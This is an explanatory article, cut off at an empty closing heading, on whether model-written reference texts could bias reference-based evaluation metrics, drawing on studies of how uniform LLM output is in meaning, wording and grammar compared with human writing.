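# Replacing human reference texts with model-written ones: how uniform output can bias evaluation

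## What reference texts do in an evaluation, and why model-written ones raise doubts

Many language tasks have no single right answer. Two good translators will render the same sentence differently, and two editors will summarize the same news story differently. To score systems on such tasks cheaply, evaluators usually have a person write a good answer in advance, called the reference, and then measure how closely each system's output, called the candidate, resembles it. The formula or trained model that measures the similarity is called a reference-based metric.

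Large language models (LLMs) can now write references too, in seconds and for very little money, but the resulting scores may not mean the same thing as scores based on human-written references. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) warned in *References Matter*, a study of how summarization scores depend on the choice of reference, that switching to model-written references could bias evaluations.

### From a news story to a score

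In an invented example, a local paper reports that a town council has voted to shut an old bridge over the winter for repairs. Two editors each write a reference summary. One writes "The council will close the old bridge until spring", and the other writes "Repairs will shut the bridge all winter". System A produces "The council will close the old crossing until spring", and system B produces "Repairs will shut the bridge until spring". A reader who knew the story would accept either system's summary.

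The simplest metric counts shared words. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. System A shares eight of its nine words with the first reference, which also has nine, so its F1 is 8/9, or 0.89. The other scores follow in the same way:

| System | F1, first reference | F1, second reference | Maximum | Mean |
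|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

With the first editor's reference, A wins comfortably. With the second editor's, B wins by a wider margin. Nothing about either system has changed.

### How the common metrics compare two texts

The F1 scores in the table are ROUGE-1 scores. ROUGE is the usual family of metrics for summarization. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

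BLEU, a metric from machine translation, is based on precision. It computes the share of the candidate's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) points out that a geometric mean is zero whenever any component is zero. System B shares no run of four words with the first reference, so its plain BLEU score against that reference is zero, although the summary is fine. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where this seldom happens.

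*CHRF* (Popović, 2015) compares sequences of characters instead of words. Its metric, chrF, averages precision and recall over sequences of up to six characters and combines them into an F-score. "Closing" therefore gets partial credit when the reference has "close", which helps in languages where word endings change a lot.

METEOR instead loosens how words are matched. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. It weights recall far more heavily than precision, using the formula 10PR/(R + 9P), and subtracts a penalty for scrambled order. In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the candidate is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match, so precision is 1, recall is 6/7, and the formula gives 0.87. The matches fall into two unbroken chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³,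 or about 2%, and the final score is 0.85.

All of these except METEOR are pure surface-overlap metrics, and METEOR's synonym list only goes so far. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, illustrate the weakness with the reference "people like foreign cars". Both BLEU and METEOR prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is the correct paraphrase. BERTScore replaces word matching with a neural network that turns each word, in its context, into a vector. It pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the candidate and averages the similarities to get recall:

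R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·x̂ⱼ

Here xᵢ are the vectors of the |x| words in the reference, and x̂ⱼ are the vectors of the words in the candidate. Precision matches words in the opposite direction, from candidate to reference, and F1 combines precision and recall.

Unlike BERTScore, the metrics BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are trained on human ratings of translations or summaries. COMET, introduced by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), takes the source, the candidate and the reference together and predicts the score a human rater would give. What it treats as close to the reference therefore depends on its training data. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained it for English-to-German after removing the lowest-rated quarter of the examples for that language pair, and its average score for the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. They also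 gave the standard version empty lines, which scored 0.335 on average for English-to-German, compared with 0.837 for a real system.

When there are several references, a metric needs a rule for combining them, and the last two columns of the table show that this rule can change which candidate scores higher. Taking the maximum favors A, which nearly copies one reference, while taking the mean favors B, which is fairly similar to both. METEOR and BERTScore take the maximum, and ROUGE has a version for each rule. BLEU pools the references and accepts a run of words that occurs in any of them. BLEURT was not designed for several references, so Casola and colleagues scored each candidate against every reference and kept the best score. Zouhar and colleagues note that COMET has no defined way to use more than one reference.

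The rule matters for model-written references when a new reference is nearly a copy of an old one. The near-copy barely changes the maximum score, but its repeated phrasing counts twice in the mean.

### Rankings, and how researchers check a metric

A score of 0.67 means little by itself. Most evaluations exist to put systems in order, and what a user takes away is the system ranking. The standard measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D), and divide the difference by the number of pairs. For n systems without ties:

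τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result runs from 1, for identical rankings, to −1, for reversed ones.

Casola and colleagues report scores for four LLMs from 2024 on SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with eleven human-written summaries each. ROUGE-1 ranks Llama 3 first (37.50), then Qwen 2.5 (36.43), Claude 3.5 (36.03) and GPT-4o (35.86). BERTScore ranks GPT-4o first (90.10), then Llama 3 (90.04), Claude 3.5 (89.83) and Qwen 2.5 (89.67). The two metrics agree on the order of two of the six pairs of systems and disagree on four, so tau is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. BLEURT ranks the systems in the same order as BERTScore, so tau between those two metrics is 1. Comparisons this small deserve little weight, because with only four systems a single swapped pair changes tau by a third.

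When metrics disagree, researchers check each one against human judgments. Raters grade a set of outputs, and researchers compute how well those grades correlate with the metric's scores for the same outputs. They can do this for whole systems or for single texts, and the two results may be very different. Banerjee and Lavie used 920 Chinese sentences, seven translation systems, four human references per sentence, and two judges who rated each translation for adequacy and fluency. Across systems, METEOR's correlation with the judges was 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. For individual translations, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331. Much of the noise in individual scores cancels out over 920 sentences, so a metric can rank systems well but still be a poor guide to the quality of any one output.

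Researchers also use rank agreement for this check. Popović used a version of Kendall's tau to test whether chrF could predict which of two translations people would prefer. Zouhar and colleagues use pairwise accuracy, the proportion of system pairs that the metric orders as humans do. (Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.) One of their experiments shows why the order of the scores matters more than their size. When they ran COMET at a coarser numerical precision to save time, its average score for English-to-German translations rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.385, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

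A metric's correlation with human ratings applies only to the references and systems used to measure it. METEOR's correlation of 0.964 was measured with four human translations per sentence, so it isn't evidence of how METEOR would do with four translations by a model. Changing the systems alone can weaken the correlation. Casola and colleagues had three raters grade LLM summaries of 48 documents in twelve genres, taken from the larger GUMSum collection, and found weak or no correlation between the common metrics and the ratings of individual summaries. Correlations were generally higher on SummEval, where the rated systems were older. Adding more human references improved the correlation on SummEval but not on GUMSum.

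### Who still uses references, and why models now write them

Metrics that need a reference still seem to be common, even though an LLM can now grade a summary directly. In the same study, Casola and colleagues recorded which metrics were used in summarization papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG). ROUGE appeared in 79% of the papers and BERTScore in 44%. These figures are slightly too low, since some of the papers ran no systems. LLM judges, which are models used to grade or compare candidates, worked without a reference in 66% of cases and with one in the rest. The survey is two years old and covers only summarization. However, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, still describe ROUGE-type metrics as widely used, and in translation the standard version of COMET also needs a reference.

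Evaluators need references, and human ones are expensive. Most summarization datasets offer a single human summary per text. Giving each of SummEval's 100 articles ten more meant collecting 1,000 summaries from crowd workers. Casola and colleagues, who needed LLM summaries as candidates, generated 2,548 of them with prompts a few lines long. Models are also faster, so a team building a new test set can have references the same day. For languages with few professional translators, a model may be the only source of references that a research group can afford, though these also tend to be the languages in which models have had the least text to learn from.

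Poor quality is no longer an obvious objection to model-written references. Some human references were never good either. The original ones in SummEval are highlights scraped from news websites, and critics have found stray facts and pointers to other articles in them. When Casola and colleagues scored these highlights against the ten crowd-written summaries, the highlights ranked below every system's output on surface-overlap metrics in all cases but one. On GUMSum, their raters did not know which summaries people had written, and they gave Claude 3.5 marks equal to or above the human average for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the four criteria used. The other three models had mixed results.

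Model text can enter an evaluation in three places. First, an evaluator may add model-written references to a human one, so that a candidate has more acceptable phrasings to match. Tianyi Tang and co-workers used LLMs to diversify existing references in 2024 and found that the metrics then agreed better with human ratings. Second, an evaluator may replace the human reference with one that a model writes, either from the source or by rewording what a person wrote. Third, a model may write the test input, meaning the question, passage or source text that the systems receive. In the bridge example, the test input would be the newspaper report.

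The risks differ in each case. Adding a model-written reference keeps the human phrasing available, and under the maximum rule it can raise a candidate's score but never lower it. Replacing the human reference removes that phrasing. A model-written test input affects the score even when there is no reference, because it determines what the systems must process.

### The doubt

In discussing the work of Tang and co-workers, Casola and colleagues write that relying on LLM output to replace human references "might introduce biases", because earlier studies had found that such output varies less than human writing and follows distinct patterns.

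The bridge story shows how that could happen. Suppose an evaluator asks three models for a reference and all three begin "The council will close the old bridge". System A has three close matches, while system B, which wrote "Repairs will shut the bridge", has none, so taking the maximum or the mean across references doesn't make up for the difference. Three human editors would have been more likely to produce a reference that resembled system B's wording. If system A also runs on a model similar to those that wrote the references, part of its lead comes from a shared habit of phrasing, which an evaluator looking only at the scores could easily mistake for better summarizing.

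This mechanism is plausible, but Casola and colleagues did not test it. People wrote every reference in their study, and LLMs supplied only the candidates. The researchers did find that summaries by different LLMs varied far less than summaries by different people, and they took this to raise an "open question" about whether LLMs can fully replace human references. They also say that LLM references could either improve evaluation or introduce biases that nobody has yet mapped.

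## How much texts by different models vary, compared with texts by different people

The doubt about model-written references rests on the claim that when several models are given the same task, their answers resemble one another more than answers by several people would. Anyone with a few models and some human texts can check this.

### Measuring between-text variation

Collect several texts written for the same task, pair them up, and measure how far apart the two texts in each pair are, as Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues did in *What Comes Next?* (2023). The average over all pairs is the between-text variation. They used three distances, each running from 0 to 1:

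- Lexical distance is the share of word n-grams in the two texts that have no match in the other text. An n-gram is a run of n neighboring words, here with n from 1 to 3.
- Syntactic distance is the same calculation after a program has replaced every word with its part of speech.
- Semantic distance compares embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes for a whole text, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

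In the bridge example, the two editors wrote "The council will close the old bridge until spring" and "Repairs will shut the bridge all winter". The summaries have sixteen words in total. Only "will", "the" and "bridge" match, once in each summary, which makes six matching words, so the lexical distance for single words is 10/16, or 0.63. The summaries share no pair of neighboring words, so the distance for word pairs is 1. For pairs of part-of-speech tags it is only 6/14, or 0.43, because both editors wrote a noun, an auxiliary, a verb and a determiner in that order.

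The single-word distance is one minus the ROUGE-1 F1 score, as long as each repeated word counts as a separate match. References that vary little in wording would therefore get high ROUGE-1 F1 scores when compared with each other.

A pair of human references normally comes from two people, so the fair comparison is with a pair of outputs from two different models. Comparing two outputs from one model instead measures how much that model repeats itself.

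Giulianelli and colleagues looked only at single models. People varied least when translating or simplifying a sentence and most when replying in a conversation. The models varied less than people in translation and simplification, but more in storytelling and dialogue. *References Matter* draws partly on this earlier study for its warning, but only half of the study's results support that warning, and its models, which included GPT-2, are much older than today's chatbots.

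### Four models and up to eleven people summarize the same text

In an appendix to *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues used the pairwise method to compare human and model summaries. The human summaries came from SummEval (eleven per article), GUMSum (five per document) and DUC2004 (mostly four headline-length summaries for each of 489 news stories). The four LLMs whose ROUGE and BERTScore rankings disagreed each wrote one summary per text. The gap between models and people was largest in syntax and meaning, but it is hard to quantify because the appendix shows it in plots without averages.

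Some of the gap probably comes from the instructions. All four models received the same prompt for a given dataset. The SummEval prompt asked for three sentences, while the GUMSum prompt asked for one sentence of at most 380 characters and included an example of the style. The human summaries in GUMSum also resembled each other more than those in the other datasets, and Casola and colleagues suspect that its tight guidelines are the reason. In SummEval, the scraped news highlights probably add to the human variation. DUC2004 is the fairest comparison in this respect, because the human writers and the models both had a limit of 75 characters and could choose between a sentence and a list of key terms.

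The comparison also covers only four models from 2024, two of them small. Still, each model wrote just one summary per text, so a model that repeats itself could not have inflated the result.

Summaries by different models may also cover similar points. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models largely agree on which parts of a text are important, but that their choices match human ratings only weakly. If so, several model-written summaries could all leave out a point that a human editor would have included.

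### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence on uniformity comes from open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such questions that people had asked chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these questions and report 25 models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times.

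Jiang and colleagues used sampling settings that allowed for plenty of variety. A model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. At a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely option, while at a temperature of 1.0 it samples from the distribution unchanged. They used 1.0 and excluded only the least likely options, which together make up the last 10% of the probability.

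Even so, answers from the same model were often similar. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 answers each model gave to each question and averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Those two models both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight of the 25 models.

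A similarity of 0.8 means little without a normal value to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only to show the scale. Such pairs usually don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison by pairing the original models' answers to the same question when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the low end of Jiang's range for different models. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, and the pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. So the convergence is real, but much of the raw score reflects the fact that both texts answer the same question.

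Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study had no human answers, so people might write "time is a river" just as often as models do. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left the data out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Anyone buying new human references from crowd workers faces the same problem.

### Adding people to the comparison

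Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, got around this by using an existing dataset in which volunteers had answered chatbot prompts. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers each, and had 23 open-weight models answer every prompt 50 times. They measured similarity with the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues:

| Two answers to the same prompt, written by | Mean similarity |
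|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

For 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than two people's answers were. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

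Length could explain part of this, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. To check this for answers by the same model, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and measured the overlap in four-character sequences, which needs no embeddings. Two answers by one model still overlapped about twice as much as answers by two people (0.268 against 0.130). They did not run this check on answers by different models, so that figure deserves somewhat less trust.

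A comparison of stories controls length better and includes more recent models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares human stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit writing forum with stories written from the same prompts by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Annotators read one story and then chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a human and a different model, they chose the model's story 91% of the time.

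A smaller result from the same study may matter more for references. When the first story was by a person, annotators judged a model's story closer to it than another person's in 73% of cases. That figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, though an LLM judge found the same pattern for the largest models on a bigger sample. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that these models write a kind of average story, which is fairly close to many human ones. A model-written summary might likewise be fairly close to most human summaries. The good summaries that score too low would then be the unusual ones, because no model-written reference would match them closely.

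### Similar meaning in different words

The bridge example imagined three models that all begin their summaries with the same words. On open-ended questions, at least, agreement that literal seems to be uncommon. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 questions, using 25 measures. Four of them correspond roughly to the semantic, syntactic and lexical distances above:

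| Distance based on | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Part-of-speech frequencies | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |

The random pairs mix answers from all questions and models. N puts the measures on a common scale:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

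An N of 1 means answers by two models differ no more than two answers by one model. An N of 0 means they differ as much as a random pair. By this standard, models are very close in meaning, fairly close in grammar, and much further apart in wording. Answers by two models have a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.18 (a distance of 0.822), compared with 0.26 for two answers by the same model. Models also differ clearly in how they open and close an answer, and in their characteristic vocabulary and formatting.

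Qiu and colleagues did not include human answers, so 0.18 could be higher than the figure for two people. Summaries of the same article will also share more words than free answers to a question. But the result suggests that a model-written reference has the phrasing of the model that wrote it, along with content that most models share.

Most of the evidence above depends on embedding similarity, which only partly matches human judgments of shared meaning. Qiu and colleagues also had people rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the raters' scores for shared meaning, while a method that matched the texts sentence by sentence reached 0.606. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

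Whether newer models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, measuring embedding distances only between models from different providers. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang's 100 questions. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the distance between model families shrinks with later release dates.

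Qiu and colleagues found the same trend in embeddings for five model families, with a 10% drop between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, however, the sentence-level distance between models grew by 9.6% and the ROUGE-L distance by 3.2%. Individual models became more repetitive on most measures. The models were fairly small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

### Why models converge

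The best evidence concerns preference training. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, then train it further to produce answers that raters, or a model used in their place, score highly. If raters usually prefer the same conventional answer, this training makes the model give that answer more often and other answers less often.

Qiu and colleagues could compare successive training stages in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The embedding distance between models fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning on examples to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, while overlap in wording increased. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared versions of a small OLMo 3 model and found that the one without preference training repeated its own stories least. These results are direct evidence, but they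 come from only two families and don't show how alike the models were before any fine-tuning.

The evidence that shared training data makes models' texts similar is more circumstantial. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many leading models probably learn from overlapping collections of web text, such as Common Crawl, and have similar training objectives. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or training on other models' output as explanations, but leave the question open. A proper test would require training otherwise identical models on separate data. Davey and colleagues found that a model's answers were more uniform, relative to people's, in languages that it translated well. More shared data could produce that pattern, but so could more preference training in those languages.

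Jiang, Davey, Qiu and their colleagues all sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so low-temperature sampling, which makes a single model repeat itself, can't explain the main results. Temperature also seems to matter less after preference training. In the experiment with OLMo 3 stories, Thennal D K and Hatzel measured how often a judge model rated a story as closer to another by the same version of the model than to a competing story. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, this rate fell from 99% to 77% for the version without preference training, but changed little for the later versions.

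### Can prompting or sampling restore variation?

Sampling methods meant to increase variety have had little success so far. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which drops words whose probability is too far below that of the most likely word, and raised the temperature to 2.0. Extreme repetition fell, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

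Changing the prompt has a larger effect, at least on the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using a plain prompt and five rewordings of it. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the effective rank of the answers, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

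This may be less disappointing for references than it looks, because an evaluator usually wants the same content in different words, and the extra variation may well be mostly in wording. But startling imagery doesn't suit a reference summary, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the answers remained as good.

Telling models to avoid what others have written helped less. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories in its group and asked it to write one as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones.

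The simplest way to make model-written references more varied is to use several models. In Davey's figures, similarity is 0.857 between texts by the same model, 0.750 between texts by two different models, and 0.657 between texts by different people, so using different models closes just over half of the gap. An evaluator who wants three model-written references should therefore take one from each of three models, and expect them to vary less than references by three people.

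## How model writing differs from human writing in vocabulary, grammar and style

Most recent measurements show that a typical model text repeats its words less than a typical human text does. Texts by different models still resemble one another, but mainly in grammar and style, so counting different words can't detect the similarity.

### Measuring vocabulary within one text

The oldest measure is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text (types) by the total number of words (tokens). The first editor's summary of the bridge story, "The council will close the old bridge until spring", has nine tokens and eight types, because "the" occurs twice. Its ratio is 8/9, or 0.89. If the editor adds "The council will reopen the bridge when the repairs are complete", the text has 20 tokens but only 13 types, and the ratio drops to 0.65.

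The editor's vocabulary hasn't become poorer. Every writer repeats more words as a text gets longer, so the raw ratio makes the longer of two texts look more repetitive. This is a serious flaw when comparing model and human writing, because models often write more.

Two common measures reduce the problem. The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, is the mean ratio over all stretches of, say, 50 consecutive words. The "measure of textual lexical diversity", or MTLD, is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to fall to 0.72, with the count restarting at the next word each time. An MTLD of 100 means that the ratio takes about 100 words to fall that far. Neither measure is much use for a one-sentence summary, which is too short to fill a single stretch.

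Both measures score each text separately, so if ten models produced the same well-written paragraph, all ten copies would get the same high score.

### The conflict over vocabulary

In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) found mixed results on whether model output varies less than human writing. *References Matter* cites their paper, among others, for the claim that it does. They ran six fairly small models on five tasks, with 10,000 inputs per task and one output per input. They measured how often words and phrases recurred across each model's outputs, using fixed-size samples so that length could not distort the result. In storytelling, the models showed less variety than people in words, grammar and meaning. In dialogue, they showed more variety in words and meaning, probably because the human dialogues were scripts for learners of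 English.

Guo and colleagues measured whether a model reuses phrases from one story to the next, which is slightly different from what an evaluator needs to know. Their figures don't show how much several answers to the same input differ, or how varied the vocabulary of a single answer is.

Evidence from single texts, however, suggests that models use a more varied vocabulary than people. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave 240 people an essay question from an English test. Half were native speakers, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate. Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each. In a stretch of 50 words, people used between 38 and 39 different words on average, whatever their education or first language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used just over 41, GPT-4.5 used 44 and o4-mini used 45. The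 study used only one question, and the participants received a flat fee and may have hurried, but the gap between models and people is large compared with the differences between groups of people.

In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) found the same pattern in 18 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They set 112 tasks in four domains: email, essays, social posts and workplace chat. Every model had a higher MTLD than the human texts in every domain. Email gives the fairest comparison because the human and model texts are of similar length. The human emails scored 101.5, and the models' emails ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5).

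However, no person answered those 112 tasks. The human emails came from employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so differences in subject and period could account for part of the gap. The three researchers also work for a company that sells AI email software. I doubt that biased this particular result, because they had considered penalizing models for low diversity and had to drop the idea when the results were the opposite of what they expected.

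*Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports an even wider gap in creative writing. In its largest group of texts, the average MTLD was 191 for model-written texts and 97 for human ones.

The age and size of the models probably explain much of the disagreement. Kendro and colleagues note that earlier comparisons often found lower lexical diversity in older ChatGPT models than in people, and higher diversity in newer ones. Guo and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, and that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also raised it. A large, recent, instruction-tuned model should therefore be at the high end of lexical diversity.

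Essays can have a high average MATTR score but vary little in their scores. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.8 words for essays by any one GPT model, compared with 1.6 to 2.1 within each group of people. Some of this uniformity comes from looking at a single model's essays. Pooling the essays of all four models gives a standard deviation of about 1.75, close to the 1.9 or so for people, because the newer models use more varied words than the older ones.

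### Different words in the same sentence

Suppose two models summarize the bridge story:

- The council will close the old bridge until spring, allowing crews to complete essential repairs.
- Officials will shut the aging crossing until March, enabling workers to finish vital maintenance.

The council summary repeats only "the", and the other repeats no words, so both have a very high type-token ratio. They share only four words ("will", "the", "until" and "to"), but from "will" onward their grammar is identical, and both end with a participle followed by a worthy purpose. The second editor's "Repairs will shut the bridge all winter" has a quite different structure.

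Lexical and syntactic diversity are also independent in real model output. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between the two. In OLMo, the one model they followed through its training stages, preference training made vocabulary more varied and grammar less varied.

Some models repeat the same opening across answers much more often than others. Roongta and colleagues sampled each model up to ten times per task and measured how often its answers began with the same five words, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24.8 and Mistral Large 91.2, although Mistral Large was about average in lexical diversity. Removing greetings such as "Hi Carol" lowered Mistral Large's score only to 90.0.

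Different models sometimes use the same opening too, though how often depends heavily on the task. For one follow-up email, 78% of the 18 models opened with the same five words, but the median across all tasks was 20%.

### Sentence constructions in news writing

To measure variety in grammar, researchers need to count constructions. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, did this with a computer grammar of English that distinguishes about 300 constructions. They applied it to opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* and to paragraphs that six models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. They summarized the counts with Shannon entropy:

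H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of constructions that are of type i. Entropy rises when there are more types and when their frequencies are more even. Four equally common constructions have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, entropy falls to 0.94. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy, which is 4 in the even case and about 2.6 in the uneven one.

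Zamaraeva and colleagues also calculated the entropy of "lexical types", which are classes of words that behave alike in a sentence. The equivalent numbers are in brackets:

| Text | Constructions | Lexical types |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.342 (28) | 4.727 (113) |
| Least varied model | 3.221 (25) | 4.700 (110) |
| Most varied model | 3.284 (27) | 4.877 (131) |

Constructions were most varied in human text, but only slightly. Its variety was equivalent to 28 equally common constructions, compared with 25 to 27 for the models. Lexical types were more varied in the text of five of the six models than in human text.

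The second result reflects grammar as well as vocabulary, because a word's lexical type depends partly on how it is used. "Law" belongs to one type as an ordinary noun and to another when a complete clause spells out its content, as in "a law that dogs must wear a leash". Zamaraeva and colleagues also counted individual dictionary entries in samples of 25,000 sentences, and the human text used more distinct entries than each model's text did. The human sample contained 5,704 entries that were missing from the smallest LLaMA model's sample, which contained 2,519 that were missing from the human one. Some of this difference may arise because many journalists wrote the human sample, while a single model wrote the other.

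Pooling the six models reversed the difference in dictionary entries, but the entropy of their constructions was still only 3.265. Using references from several models may therefore add words but not much grammatical variety.

All six models dated from before October 2023 and had no instruction tuning, so they are poor stand-ins for the models that write references today. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al., 2026) repeated the study with instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Both kinds of diversity were lower than in the older models, with an especially large drop in lexical types. Sentence length was also more uniform. About 32% of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 1% to 4% of the newer models'.

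Part of that change may come from the prompt. The older models continued a text, while the newer ones were told to write a paragraph of several sentences. Gude and colleagues also found that the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, but this may be because they had seen only a headline. A model summarizing a full article might include such details.

The gap in grammar looks wider in stories. Guo and colleagues found that over 99% of the sentence structures in model-written stories fell within the range of human ones, but the models' range covered only 35% to 75% of the human structures. Someone checking model-written references one by one would probably notice nothing odd, because the narrower range is visible only across the whole set.

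Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared the grammar of 12 journalists. The journalists differed more from one another than they did from the models, and the models barely differed among themselves. The researchers conclude that a model writes like an average author, much as the story comparison by Thennal D K and Hatzel suggested for plots. However, the journalists covered different stories while the models all worked from the same headlines, which must account for some of the greater variation among the journalists.

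### Grammatical habits

Models also use certain constructions much more often than people do. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and gave six models the first 500 words or so of each. The models had to write 500 more in the same style, and the researchers compared the result with what the human author had actually written next. They counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o differed from the human authors most clearly in these:

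| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "..., allowing crews to finish" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the bridge is old worries drivers" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "closure" from "close" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "safe and reliable" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The bridge was closed" | about half |

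The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models showed similar patterns, while the output of the Llama 3 base models, which had no such training, was much closer to human writing. Larger models were no closer than smaller ones. A classifier that used only these features misclassified just 4.2% of model texts as human.

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models also resolves an apparent contradiction. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that people used more participial clauses than base models did. In the follow-up with instruction-tuned models, participial clauses were among the constructions that most distinguished the models from the journalists.

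The words that models overuse seem to change faster than their grammar. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts in the study by Reinhart and colleagues, but the typical model in SlopBench used "tapestry" and similar words no more often than people did. Models' heavy use of participles and nominalizations has lasted longer. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it for nearly every model and type of text tested, with the Qwen models' fiction as the exception. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), model-written statistics reports contained more of both than reports by students or experts. Removing words like "tapestry" from a set of model-written references will therefore leave most of the model's style in place.

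### Measuring a shift in style

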